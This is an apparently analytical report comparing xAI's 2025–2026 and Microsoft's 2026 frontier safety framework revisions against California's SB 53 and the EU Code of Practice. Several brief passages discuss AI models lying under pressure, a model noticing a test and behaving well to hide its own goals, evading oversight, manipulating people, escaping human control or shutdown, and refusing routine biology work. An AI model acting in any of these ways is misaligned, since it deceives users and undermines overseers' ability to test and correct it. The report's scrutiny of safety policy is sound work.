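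There is some case for an honesty limit, because developers can't expect dishonesty to disappear as models improve. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to know more but be less honest. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time, which is some evidence that their test measures lying.

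The lying test is weak evidence about loss of control. ailabwatch objects that a model that lies in the test is going along with a role or an instruction, which has little to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own. A model that did hide such goals might notice the test and behave well, and xAI concedes in the same framework that a system may change its behavior if it recognizes a test. xAI has since addressed part of ailabwatch's criticism. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 1.9% on a corrected version of the test that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Outsiders could at least check whether a model met the 50% limit, since anyone with access to the model can run the public questions.

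xAI left itself a way around both limits. Besides the "may utilize" in its introduction, it wrote near the end that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. It also planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, and repeated the plan in December without having added any. Both limits lasted until June 2026, when xAI removed them.

### What xAI changed in December

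Almost every sentence of the August framework reappears in the version xAI published on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. Besides the new title and casualty figure, the changes are a statement that the framework complies with SB 53, a few added sentences, and a disclosure about training data at the end.

SB 53 doesn't require a statement of compliance, and xAI's addresses none of the act's ten items. The statement is also open to doubt, because xAI covered only half of item six. That item includes both when a company updates its framework and how it decides that a modified model needs a new public report. xAI added that it would update the framework before launching major new capabilities and in response to incidents, but it wrote nothing about modified models.

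xAI evidently copied the benchmark list in its December version from the August PDF without rereading it. In the August PDF, a footnote and a page number interrupt the description of a biology test where it crosses a page break. In December, both are part of the text, so the description contains the title of a paper about a different test, followed by "4 protocols were modified", where the 4 is the old page number. Another sentence is split across two bullet points. xAI did correct the section numbering, and it removed the "5" from "5 critical steps", where the list had only four main entries. The errors don't change which tests xAI uses, but they make it less likely that xAI reconsidered its choice of tests for this version.

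The training-data disclosure falls under a different law, California's AB 2013, which also took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data covering 12 categories of information (Goodwin, 2026). xAI sued to overturn the law on 29 December 2025, the day before it published the disclosure. In the complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI has appealed.

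xAI disclosed little. It described its datasets as holding "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" (a token is a short piece of text), and it printed the same paragraph about its sources twice. None of this concerns catastrophic risk.

### New practices and new names

The remaining additions match SB 53's list closely.

| December addition | SB 53 item | August equivalent | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
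| Refers to NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Frontier Model Forum | 1: standards | None by name | Names a practice |
| Reviews test results and safeguards before release | 4: review before release | Tests that xAI reported in model cards | Names an existing practice |
| Reviews risks such as "oversight evasion" before extensive internal rollout | 4 and 10: internal use | None | Probably new |
| Encrypts weights, limits access by role, monitors transfers | 7: security of weights | A general claim of adequate security | Names practices, probably existing |
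| Makes risk owners monitor for critical incidents | 8: incidents | Monitoring of Grok on X | Partly new |
| Makes risk owners carry out periodic audits | 9: internal governance | Regular review of adherence | Unclear |

xAI's sentence on standards commits it to very little. It "references" the US standards agency's risk framework, an international standard for managing AI systems, and guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also mentions integrating them into its benchmarks, but the four benchmarks for dangerous capabilities are the same as in August. A certificate from an outside auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 would show that xAI follows at least that standard, and so would a list of tests or safeguards that changed because of one.

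The December framework's sentence about review before release almost certainly describes an existing practice. In November 2025, when the August framework was still in force, xAI described its "pre-deployment safety testing" of Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which came out in April, reports several of the same tests of refusals and resistance to attack, although it describes the testing as having "a focus on catastrophic risk". Evidence of a new practice would be a release that xAI delayed or changed because of a review, or a rule about which results would stop a release.

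Encryption and access controls are ordinary security measures, so xAI probably had them before December. If it introduced them only then, its August claim to have security "sufficient" against a motivated thief without state backing was hard to justify. ailabwatch found that claim implausible, partly because Elon Musk said a week later that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. ailabwatch suggests it would help to have an auditor examine xAI's security and comment on it publicly, or to publish results from simulated break-ins with the sensitive details removed.

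The change to monitoring is harder to judge. xAI already monitored Grok's behavior on X, and in December it added automatic alerts for "threshold breaches". If these alerts track the 1-in-20 limit, xAI would be estimating the answer rate in live use, which is a better test of the safeguard than a fixed set of questions. xAI could settle this by describing what the alerts measure and how many have been triggered.

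Under the December framework, xAI's risk owners, the staff responsible for reducing particular risks, also audit whether the company is carrying out the framework. This overlap is an obvious weakness. xAI doesn't say how often they do these audits or who reads the results. An audit report with dates and findings would show that the audits happen, and a different auditor would make them more convincing.

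The December framework's practice on internal use is the best candidate for a real safeguard. The August framework had no rule about internal use, though the drafts had at least stated an intention to have safeguards before broad internal deployment. Since December, xAI's published practice has been to review whether a new model might evade oversight before giving many employees access to it. The practice is still loosely worded, because xAI defines neither "extensive rollout" nor what it would do after a bad review. The best evidence that xAI follows it would be a review dated before such a rollout. The summaries on internal use that SB 53 requires might mention one, but they are confidential. The act also has no mechanism for independently verifying that a company followed its framework, as Gallagher complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

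None of xAI's additions address the items on thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, or outside assessors. For these, xAI relied on its August wording, which mentions "independent third-party assessments" of its models' hacking ability without naming the assessor. The Grok 4 model card at first named the UK AI Security Institute, according to ailabwatch, but xAI removed the name within two days without announcing the change.

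The December version also keeps the discretion that xAI gave itself in August. xAI still "may" publish its test results and the findings of its reviews, and "may" redact them. SB 53 overrides some of this discretion by requiring a public summary for each new model. Publishing other items, such as the share of xAI's code that its models write, remains optional.

The four emergency steps remain optional too. SB 53 doesn't require a company to switch off a dangerous system. The Code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks comes closer to requiring this, though the company itself judges which risks are acceptable.

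## xAI's June 2026 rewrite

xAI replaced most of its framework in a version that took effect on 30 June 2026, six months after a December update that made smaller changes. The new version has a different structure and relies on the EU Code rather than SB 53. In the December version, xAI stated that it complied with SB 53 and quoted the act's definition of catastrophic risk. In the June version, it does not mention the act, credits the Code in two footnotes, and uses the EU's term "systemic risk" throughout.

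The rewrite keeps enough old sentences, for example on jailbreaks and loss of control, that the two versions can be compared side by side. The verdicts below again depend on whether some conduct would violate one version but not the other. The last column names the regime that asked for the new wording. "Topic" means the regime required xAI to cover the subject but let xAI decide what to say about it.

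| Commitment | December 2025 | June 2026 | Verdict | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | xAI's "AI models" | xAI's "frontier AI models" | Narrowed | Neither |
| Harmful manipulation | Not mentioned | One of four main risks | Added | Code |
| Full risk assessment | No stated frequency | At least once a year, with optional smaller tests after listed triggers | Added | Code (topic) |
| Condition for going ahead | A balance of "various factors" | Only if xAI finds the systemic risks acceptable | Added | Code |
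| Release where benefits outweigh a benchmark risk | Allowed | No such exception | Added | Neither |
| Restricted answers for vetted users, or where the information is public | Allowed | No such exception | Added | Neither |
| Cyberattacks | Basic refusal policy | Refusal training, filters and monitoring | Added | Code (topic) |
| Numerical limits | Under 1 in 20 restricted answers; under 1 in 2 lies | None; refers to unstated "risk tiers" | Narrowed | Neither |
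| Named tests | Six | None | Narrowed | Neither |
| Blocked steps towards biological and chemical weapons | Listed in detail | "Bottlenecks", with no list | Narrowed | Neither |
| Prompts that trigger heightened safeguards | Foreseeable risk of mass violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks | Demonstrated intent concerning weapons of mass destruction | Narrowed | Neither |
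| Internal use | Review before extensive rollout | Only the general condition for going ahead | Narrowed | Neither |
| Outside experts | Four named partners; independent assessments of hacking ability | None | Narrowed | Neither |
| Theft of model weights | Security "sufficient" against a motivated thief without state backing | A written goal that also covers state-sponsored attackers | Added and narrowed | Code (topic) |
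| Checks on adherence | Periodic audits by risk owners; regular review | Legal and compliance reviews | Added and narrowed | SB 53 (topic) |
| Staff concerns | Anonymous reporting, protected from retaliation | None | Narrowed | Neither |
| Incidents | "May" notify police | "Will" investigate, and "will" report where the law requires it | Added and narrowed | Both |
| Updates to the framework | Before major new capabilities and after incidents | "Periodically" | Narrowed | Neither |
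| Definition of catastrophic risk | SB 53's | None | Reformatted | Neither |

The change in the first row may matter more than it seems. xAI doesn't explain which of its models count as frontier models, so it is unclear whether the framework would still cover a smaller coding model like Grok Code Fast 1.

### Sentences from the Code

xAI's new process for analyzing a risk has five steps. xAI gathers general information, tests the model, models the risk, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and monitors the model after release. The Code has the same five steps in the same order. For the first, both texts run through web searches, literature reviews, market analysis, reviews of training data, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews, and both finish with surveys and community consultations on how models affect people, "including vulnerable groups".

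Small details show that xAI copied these passages. xAI used the British spellings "analysing" and "modelling" in them, but wrote "analyzing" when it described its thresholds. It also kept the Code's brackets, listing "(anonymous) reporting channels" and "(serious) incident reporting forms" as ways to monitor a model. Another footnote credits the Code for an "early analysis" that arrived at four main risk domains, the same four as the Code's.

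Copied steps are weak evidence of what a company does, though a company that wants the AI Office to recognize its process has good reason to borrow a regulator's words. xAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the model card it published two weeks later for its next model, Grok 4.5, contains no such estimate. xAI may have put one in the report that the Code requires it to send to the AI Office.

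The most important commitment in xAI's new framework matches the Code's. xAI "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Under the Code, a signatory that finds the risks unacceptable will withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. xAI kept the lead-in to this list but changed "will" to "may", and replaced the language on withholding and recalling models with its old paragraph on tiered availability. The company "may" reserve full functionality for trusted parties, vary features by type of user, or run the analysis again.

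As a signatory, xAI is still supposed to do what the Code describes. But when California's Attorney General examines whether xAI has followed its framework, the standard is the wording xAI wrote.

### What xAI added

The promise to stop is still an improvement. Under the December text, xAI could have released a model that was dangerously good at breaking into computer networks. Neither numerical limit concerned hacking, and xAI had reserved the right to release where the benefits outweighed a benchmark risk. In June it deleted that reservation, and it must now stop both development and release if it judges the hacking risk unacceptable. METR had found no condition for halting development in xAI's framework in December 2025, so the new rule closes a gap between the framework and the Seoul promise.

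The weakness is that xAI makes the judgment itself, against standards it hasn't published. It could break the promise by going ahead without an assessment or against its own finding. Its employees might notice, but outsiders almost certainly wouldn't.

Harmful manipulation is new to the framework, though xAI was already testing for it. In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported results on MakeMeSay, a game in which the model must trick another model into saying a codeword without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the risk was not significant. The opponent was a version of Grok 3 Mini, an older and smaller model, and xAI called the game "particularly simple".

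In June xAI added a section on how it addresses each of the other three risks, but it wrote none for manipulation and names no safeguard specific to it. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July under the company's new trading name, reports no manipulation test, and neither does the Grok 4.6 card from August. xAI had published a measurement of this risk before its framework covered it, but published none for these next two models. The row still counts as "added" because the condition for going ahead now applies to manipulation, but the addition is limited so far.

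The commitment to yearly assessments is more credible. xAI now promises a full assessment at least every 12 months and lists four events that may prompt smaller tests in between: an updated model, a serious incident, a riskier use of the model, or a reason to doubt that the risks are still acceptable. A year is a long time for a company that released Grok 4.20 in April, Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August, but xAI also requires evaluations before public release. The list also partly fills a gap in the December version, which did not address modified models.

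The models' capabilities may better explain the changes on cyberattacks. In December xAI rated its models below a human professional at hacking. In June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it added filters, monitoring of live use and training to refuse hacking requests. In July SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5, with its safeguards off, scored 80.4% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software flaws. The highest score it listed was 83.8%. A company with a model that capable would need stronger safeguards even if it had not signed the Code.

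The June framework adds security commitments but drops a claim about how well xAI's security works. xAI now promises to keep a written Security Goal that names the attackers it defends against, and to review that goal every year. Its list includes state-sponsored attackers, which the Code does not require. The framework also names two outside standards: NIST 800-171, a set of US requirements for organizations that handle sensitive but unclassified government information, and SOC 2 Type II, an examination in which an independent auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. It no longer claims, as the December version did, that xAI's security is good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing. If a criminal gang stole Grok's weights, the theft would disprove the December claim but would not contradict the June framework, in which xAI only undertakes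 to name the attackers its measures are meant to stop.

The deleted exceptions matter less than they seem to. xAI no longer reserves the right to give vetted users restricted answers, but it still "may" offer full functionality to trusted parties, which could have much the same effect. It also dropped the exception for information that anyone can find with an internet search. SB 53 has a similar exception for risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), so xAI's June text is stricter than the statute on this point.

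### What xAI removed

The December framework set only two numerical limits that a model had to meet before release, one on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions and one on lying under pressure. xAI now writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and checks whether a model has reached "a threshold", but it does not state any tier or threshold. The Code's demand for measurable tiers probably explains why xAI refers to tiers, but not why it deleted its numbers.

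The rewrite also removed all six named tests. That is defensible, since tests become outdated and so do policies that name them. By April, xAI was reporting no result for BioLP-bench, a test of spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols that its December framework listed among the tests it used. But in December xAI had also reserved the right to revise its list, so it could have named different tests instead.

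The list of blocked steps was the most concrete thing xAI had published about biological and chemical weapons. A tester could check whether Grok refused a request for something on it, such as help with getting around supply controls or with high-containment laboratory work in unapproved facilities. xAI still "works to identify" the bottlenecks an attacker would face and to place safeguards there, but it names none. It also cut the names of the four organizations that had helped draw up the list: SecureBio, the US standards agency NIST, the research institute RAND, and EBRC, an engineering biology consortium.

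The June rewrite also changes when the stronger safeguards apply. The December version applied them to any prompt that posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks. The June version applies them to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or proliferate weapons of mass destruction. The old wording clearly covered a dangerous technical question asked with no hint of a motive. Whether the new wording covers it depends on how xAI interprets intent, though one of xAI's examples, a request to help make common chemical warfare agents, doesn't seem to need a stated motive. Cyberattacks now have their own section. The rule no longer covers mass violence with ordinary weapons, although xAI still trains its models to refuse requests that show criminal intent.

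xAI was careless with that basic refusal policy too. Its models are now supposed to decline requests showing clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". Dual-use work is work that can serve good or bad ends, and it includes a great deal of ordinary virology. Read literally, the rule would have Grok turn away vaccine researchers. The company evidently doesn't mean this, because in a later post about biology tests SpaceXAI described wrongly refusing routine biological work as a risk "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use".

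Some of the deletions leave the framework covering less of SB 53's list than it did in December. xAI no longer mentions outside assessors. It still says it will review the framework "periodically", but it has dropped the two triggers it gave before. It has also removed the review for "oversight evasion" before a wide internal rollout, leaving only the general condition on "the use of the model". The template framework that METR (2025) wrote with both regimes in mind has headings for independent external evaluators, reports on internal use and triggers for reassessing the framework, none of which has an equivalent in xAI's June text.

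The rewrite also drops xAI's December commitments to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. California law fills part of the gap. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) lists whistleblower protections among the duties of large developers, but Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes them as covering only "certain covered employees", whereas xAI's promise of protection covered employees generally. xAI also cut "safety culture" as an example of what it might examine after an incident. An earlier edition of the template, also by METR (2025), has a heading on promoting a healthy risk culture.

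In the same month as the rewrite, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company and its parent SpaceX, alleging that xAI had dismissed him for raising safety concerns, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), which drew on TechCrunch. Neither company had commented at the time of the report. Kim left in September 2025, and nothing connects the lawsuit to the edit.

xAI has replaced risk owners' audits of their own work with legal and compliance reviews. It is harder to judge whether this change is an improvement. The reviewers are more independent, but lawyers may not notice if a biology filter stops working.

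### What the model cards still contain

Some of what xAI removed from the framework still appears in its model cards. In August, xAI reported Grok 4.6's scores on two tests that the old framework named, the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. xAI also still uses outside testers. Unnamed evaluators probed Grok 4.20's refusals and audited it for deception, and they tested the hacking ability of an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6.

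The cards omit the old limits but report results relevant to them. With every safeguard switched on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions, and Grok 4.6 refused all of both. These results are within the old limit of answering 1 in 20. Another xAI test uses biology questions that are not malicious but whose answers could help someone build a weapon. Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most severe of these, apparently with the production filters off, which would be outside the limit. Outsiders cannot tell which set of questions is closer to the private set xAI used for its old criterion.

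SpaceXAI explicitly stated its change on lying, writing in July that Grok 4.5's low dishonesty rate "is tracked as a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% on a corrected version of MASK, and Grok 4.20 had scored 27% on a modified version in April. Both rates were well below the old 50% limit, so keeping the limit would not have blocked either model at the time.

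The cards also contain the best evidence that the missing thresholds exist. xAI wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that its framework "defines the capability thresholds" and that the model scored below them on dual-use knowledge. But the 30 June framework, which the card cites, does not define them. Either xAI has a fuller version that does, or the statement is wrong.

If the thresholds exist, they are probably high. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the average for expert virologists, and xAI counts that test among its "safety-threshold" evaluations. Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% on WMDP's biology questions, against a human baseline of 61%, and SpaceXAI still described its dual-use knowledge as "sub-threshold". If each threshold is simply a score on one test, it must be above 67.4% for the virology test and above 90.9% for WMDP biology. But the thresholds may combine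 several results or depend on something other than a score.

### Whether xAI explained the changes

Under SB 53's 30-day rule, xAI's justification for the rewrite was due by 30 July. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) describes the requirement as "a brief justification", so a few paragraphs would probably have been enough.

xAI gave no justification in the framework, which has no changelog and doesn't mention that an earlier version existed. SpaceXAI gave none in the Grok 4.5 card, which came out within the 30 days, and the company's discussion of the framework in the August card doesn't mention that anything had changed. A week before the rewrite, xAI's *Trust & Safety* page still told readers that the company publishes its framework "to keep the community informed". xAI may have posted an explanation somewhere else on its website, but the framework contains no link to one.

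SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification if xAI is a large frontier developer and the change was material. xAI implied in December that it was such a developer by stating that its framework complied with the act. Deleting both release limits was very likely a material change. If xAI published no justification anywhere, it probably broke SB 53, and it also broke the promise it made in Seoul to give the public its reasons for changes.

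The 30 June text still seems to be current. xAI cited it in August, and by September SpaceXAI was linking to its framework from the post about biology tests. Checking for a newer version means searching under several company names. The framework is in the name of xAI LLC, the July card uses SpaceXAI, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 12 October, identify the company as SpaceXAI LLC, trading as SpaceXSI. No later framework appears to have come out under any of these names. The terms of service link to their previous version, but the framework does not.

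### Moved to confidential filings, or withdrawn?

On a charitable reading, the details are now in a fuller version of the framework that the AI Office holds. This fits well with xAI's references to tiers it doesn't print and its claim in the August card that the framework defines thresholds. The review of internal use may have moved into xAI's confidential summaries for California. Steptoe notes that the state office receiving such reports must not pass on trade secrets, even to legislators.

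This is plausible for the thresholds, but it doesn't excuse xAI in California, because SB 53 requires a company to describe its redactions and the June text describes none.

It also can't explain most of the other deletions. MASK is a public test, and the 50% limit had been public and in force for ten months. A promise not to retaliate against employees reveals nothing useful to attackers or competitors. SpaceXAI describes the MASK result as no longer pass/fail, which suggests that the company dropped the criterion in practice as well as from the published text.

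Other companies kept more material public. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and kept its existing Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach. Microsoft appended its capability thresholds and a change log to its February framework. xAI could have done either, but it used its one public document for the European process.

Most likely, xAI has tiers that it shows the AI Office and has withdrawn the lying limit, the staff protections and the named tests. For outsiders, an unpublished commitment and a withdrawn one have much the same effect. The lying limit had already worked once as a public check, in September 2025, when The Information reported that xAI had broken its own policy with Grok Code Fast 1. ailabwatch had spotted the breach by comparing the model's dishonesty rate with the published limit. If xAI released an equally dishonest model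 today, nobody could show from its published framework that it had done anything wrong.

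## Microsoft's February 2026 revision

Microsoft was more careful with its one revision than xAI was with its June 2026 rewrite. It kept the structure and most of the sentences of its February 2025 document, and added a change log entry giving reasons for the changes. The two versions match almost paragraph by paragraph, so readers can check those reasons against the text.

### How the framework works

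Before any testing for dangerous abilities, Microsoft screens a model with what it calls a leading indicator assessment. This measures six general skills: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats these skills as precursors of dangerous abilities. For instance, a model that plans and programs badly is unlikely to be much use in a cyberattack. Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since easier ones no longer separate strong models from each other.

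A model that shows "frontier capabilities" in the screening gets a deeper assessment for the specific dangers Microsoft tracks. The testers try to find out everything the model can do by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose), improving its prompts or connecting it to tools. They are supposed to match the resources of the attackers they are considering. They can also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

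The deeper assessment rates the model low, medium, high or critical on each capability, before any safeguards are applied. The levels are defined by descriptions, not test scores. For cyberattacks, a model is high risk if it meaningfully helps someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks. It is critical if, for example, it helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities. For autonomy, a model is rated high if it can do a range of tasks that would take a person several days, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level. It is rated critical if it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labor.

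Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium risk with ordinary safeguards. Before releasing one rated high or critical, it must add security meant to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders. It may also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or release it first to a small group of trusted users. Microsoft then tests the model again, and its rating must fall to low or medium.

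The executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision. Anyone recommending release to them must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release it securely.

Microsoft also promises that if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. Microsoft's voluntary *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains the same promise. The promise depends on Microsoft's own judgment of what counts as sufficient mitigation.

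The February 2026 revision changed which models enter the process, how often Microsoft repeats parts of it, and how much Microsoft promises to tell others. It did not change the pause promise or any of the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy.

### What the change log covers

Besides naming the Code, SB 53 and New York's law (the RAISE Act), Microsoft's change log lists six items:

- adding harmful manipulation and loss of control as tracked capabilities;
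- adjusting how often Microsoft updates the framework, "to align with regulatory obligations";
- aligning the framework's scope with that of regulations;
- adjusting how often Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment, to align with "emerging industry standards";
- defining which heavily fine-tuned models are in scope;
- other edits "for clarity and transparency".

This is better than xAI's silence, and it partly fulfils the Seoul promise to give the public reasons for changes. But readers can't tell from "adjusting" that, in both cases, Microsoft now does something less often.

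*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the individual commitments in both versions and found 21 material changes. Microsoft had weakened nine commitments, strengthened four and added eight. The log clearly identified three of these changes, referred vaguely to five and omitted 13. That is the highest share of omitted changes among the eight revisions, by six companies, for which the developer published an account. The log for one Google DeepMind revision omitted three of 27 changes.

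The exact share is uncertain because there are only 21 changes and a vague mention is hard to distinguish from none. Zhu used language models for the first round of coding and for the repeat checks, and no second person coded the texts independently. But anyone can check the main finding by comparing the log with the two versions.

| Commitment | February 2025 | February 2026 | Verdict | In the change log? |
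|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Three | Five, with no thresholds for the new two | Added | Yes |
| Models screened | Over 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, or frontier ability intended or expected | Models covered by frontier AI laws, and heavy fine-tunes | Added and narrowed | Yes, without the direction |
| Timing of screening | During and after pre-training, before release, and at least every six months | Also after post-training | Added | No |
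| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | Defined | Undefined | Unclear | No |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the model's risk profile | Narrowed | Yes, without the direction |
| Outside evaluators | Take part "as appropriate" | Microsoft engages them in ways that suit the risk | Added | No |
| Serious incidents | Channels for reporting; fixes as appropriate | Also investigations, reports to regulators and reviews afterwards | Added | No |
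| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Given as an example | No mention | Narrowed | No |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every 12 months | Narrowed | Yes, without the direction |
| Publishing revisions | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if material | Added | Not clearly |
| Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Four levels each | The same | Unchanged | Not applicable |
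| Promise to pause | Development and deployment | The same | Unchanged | Not applicable |

### New capabilities without thresholds

Microsoft now tracks a model's ability to escape human control, so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. It also tracks the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". Microsoft added both because they are among the Code's four named risks. It kept advanced autonomy as a separate capability, although the Code doesn't list it separately.

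The appendix has no thresholds for either addition. Microsoft writes instead that it is researching how to evaluate models for these risks before release and how to set "risk acceptance criteria". Microsoft assigns scores based on the thresholds, so a tester who found that a model was alarmingly good at manipulating people would have no level to give it, and the rules for high and critical models wouldn't apply.

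The screening isn't well suited to the new capabilities either. Persuasion isn't among the six skills it covers, and a model could be very persuasive without being a strong programmer. Microsoft intends to move towards screening for all five dangers directly as tests improve, but it had the same plan for the original three in 2025.

The additions still have some effect. Microsoft now describes a risk modeling process for each tracked capability, in which it works out, with input from outside experts, who might use a model to cause harm, how they would do it, and which technical obstacles they would face. The pause promise also covers any risk Microsoft identifies, even one without a threshold. Microsoft would break its framework if it released a model it had found it couldn't keep under control.

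Microsoft is more open about the gap than xAI, which refers to risk tiers that it doesn't publish. Microsoft says it is still working on its criteria. That makes it harder to explain the gap charitably, by supposing that Microsoft had privately shown its criteria to the AI Office. If it had no criteria in February 2026, it had none to show, though the Code calls for measurable tiers. Microsoft may have set some since.

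Microsoft's revision also includes no specific commitment about the last item on SB 53's list, a company's own use of its models. Microsoft tests models before "deployment" but doesn't explain whether that term includes giving a model to its own staff.

### Which models Microsoft screens

The change in scope is the hardest to judge because it makes Microsoft screen some models it could have skipped before and lets it skip others.

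Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft screened any model that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities", and any other model that it expected might have them. It also screened every model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to pre-train. (Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) Microsoft acknowledged that computing power is an imperfect guide to ability, which is a good reason to screen for expected capabilities as well.

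Since February 2026, Microsoft has screened any model "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and it names the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples. It also screens any model it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing power used for the original. If another company made the original and the figure is unknown, Microsoft uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as the cutoff. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the same test and fallback to determine when a company that modifies a model becomes legally responsible for it.

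The EU's law has the lowest threshold of the three, at 10^25 FLOP compared with 10^26 in California and New York. The threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act, as quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), applies to "the cumulative amount of computation used for [a model's] training", which includes more than pre-training.

Three made-up models show what the new rules do.

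| Model | Screened under the 2025 text? | Screened under the 2026 text? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch with 3×10^25 FLOP | Only if Microsoft intended or expected frontier ability | Yes, if EU law applies to it | Added |
| Trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, with a surprising jump in ability | Yes, once Microsoft expected frontier ability | Only if a law covers it because of its abilities | Narrowed |
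| Another company's model of unknown size, fine-tuned with 4×10^24 FLOP | Only if Microsoft intended or expected frontier ability | Yes | Added |

The 3×10^25 model used 30% of the computing power required by Microsoft's old trigger, but three times the EU's threshold. In 2025, Microsoft could have skipped the screening by judging the model unexceptional. That judgment no longer matters, which is an improvement. However, the EU's rules apply only to models a company puts on the EU market. If Microsoft sold this model only in the United States, it could argue that no law covers it, since the model is well below the American thresholds.

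A compute threshold misses small models that are unexpectedly capable. For example, a better training method could let a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP outperform all others at software engineering. The old framework required screening as soon as Microsoft expected that such a model might have frontier capabilities, but the February 2026 version has no such trigger.

EU law might still cover the model, because the Act can classify a model by what it can do, and the Commission can designate one that is below the threshold. But answering that legal question requires first measuring the model's abilities, which is the purpose of the screening. Microsoft could have avoided the problem by adding the legal trigger and keeping its old sentence.

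The cutoff for the fine-tuned model is one-third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. The fine-tuning used 4×10^24 FLOP, so Microsoft has to screen the result. If the original developer then announces that it trained the base model with 5×10^25 FLOP, the cutoff rises to about 1.7×10^25, and Microsoft no longer has to screen the same fine-tuned model under this rule. The rule therefore allows the most unscreened modification of the largest models, which are often the most capable. A proportional rule makes sense for deciding who is legally responsible for a model, but less sense for deciding whether the model might be dangerous.

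One of Microsoft's models is close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft AI (2026), the company's model-building division, describes MAI-Thinking-1 as having a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), of which 35 billion are active at a time. It trained the underlying model on about 33.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 35 billion × 33.5 trillion, or about 7×10^24 FLOP. That is 70% of the EU's threshold and 7% of California's. The division then improved the model through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that computation also counts towards the total. The estimate is too rough to show whether the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

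On the launch page, Microsoft AI calls MAI-Thinking-1 the "most cost-efficient frontier-class model in its tier". But Microsoft's old text defined frontier capabilities as going well beyond the best existing models in one skill, or beyond them in most skills. MAI-Thinking-1 is strong for its size, which is a lower bar. Neither version clearly required Microsoft to screen it. By the same estimate, Microsoft probably isn't a frontier developer under SB 53 unless it has started a training run more than ten times larger than MAI-Thinking-1's.

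The framework's scope can also change without Microsoft editing anything, because it is tied to the law. If the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold and a court struck down SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the framework would immediately cover fewer models.

### What happens after the screening

In 2026 Microsoft deleted its definition of frontier capabilities but still uses the phrase to decide whether a model moves from screening to the deeper assessment. The deletion may not be a loss, because the old definition, read strictly, let a model skip the deeper assessment if it merely matched its rivals, even if those rivals could already help with serious cyberattacks. Microsoft's thresholds describe how dangerous a model is, and a model can cross one without being ahead of its rivals. But without a definition, outsiders can't tell when Microsoft has to do the deeper assessment.

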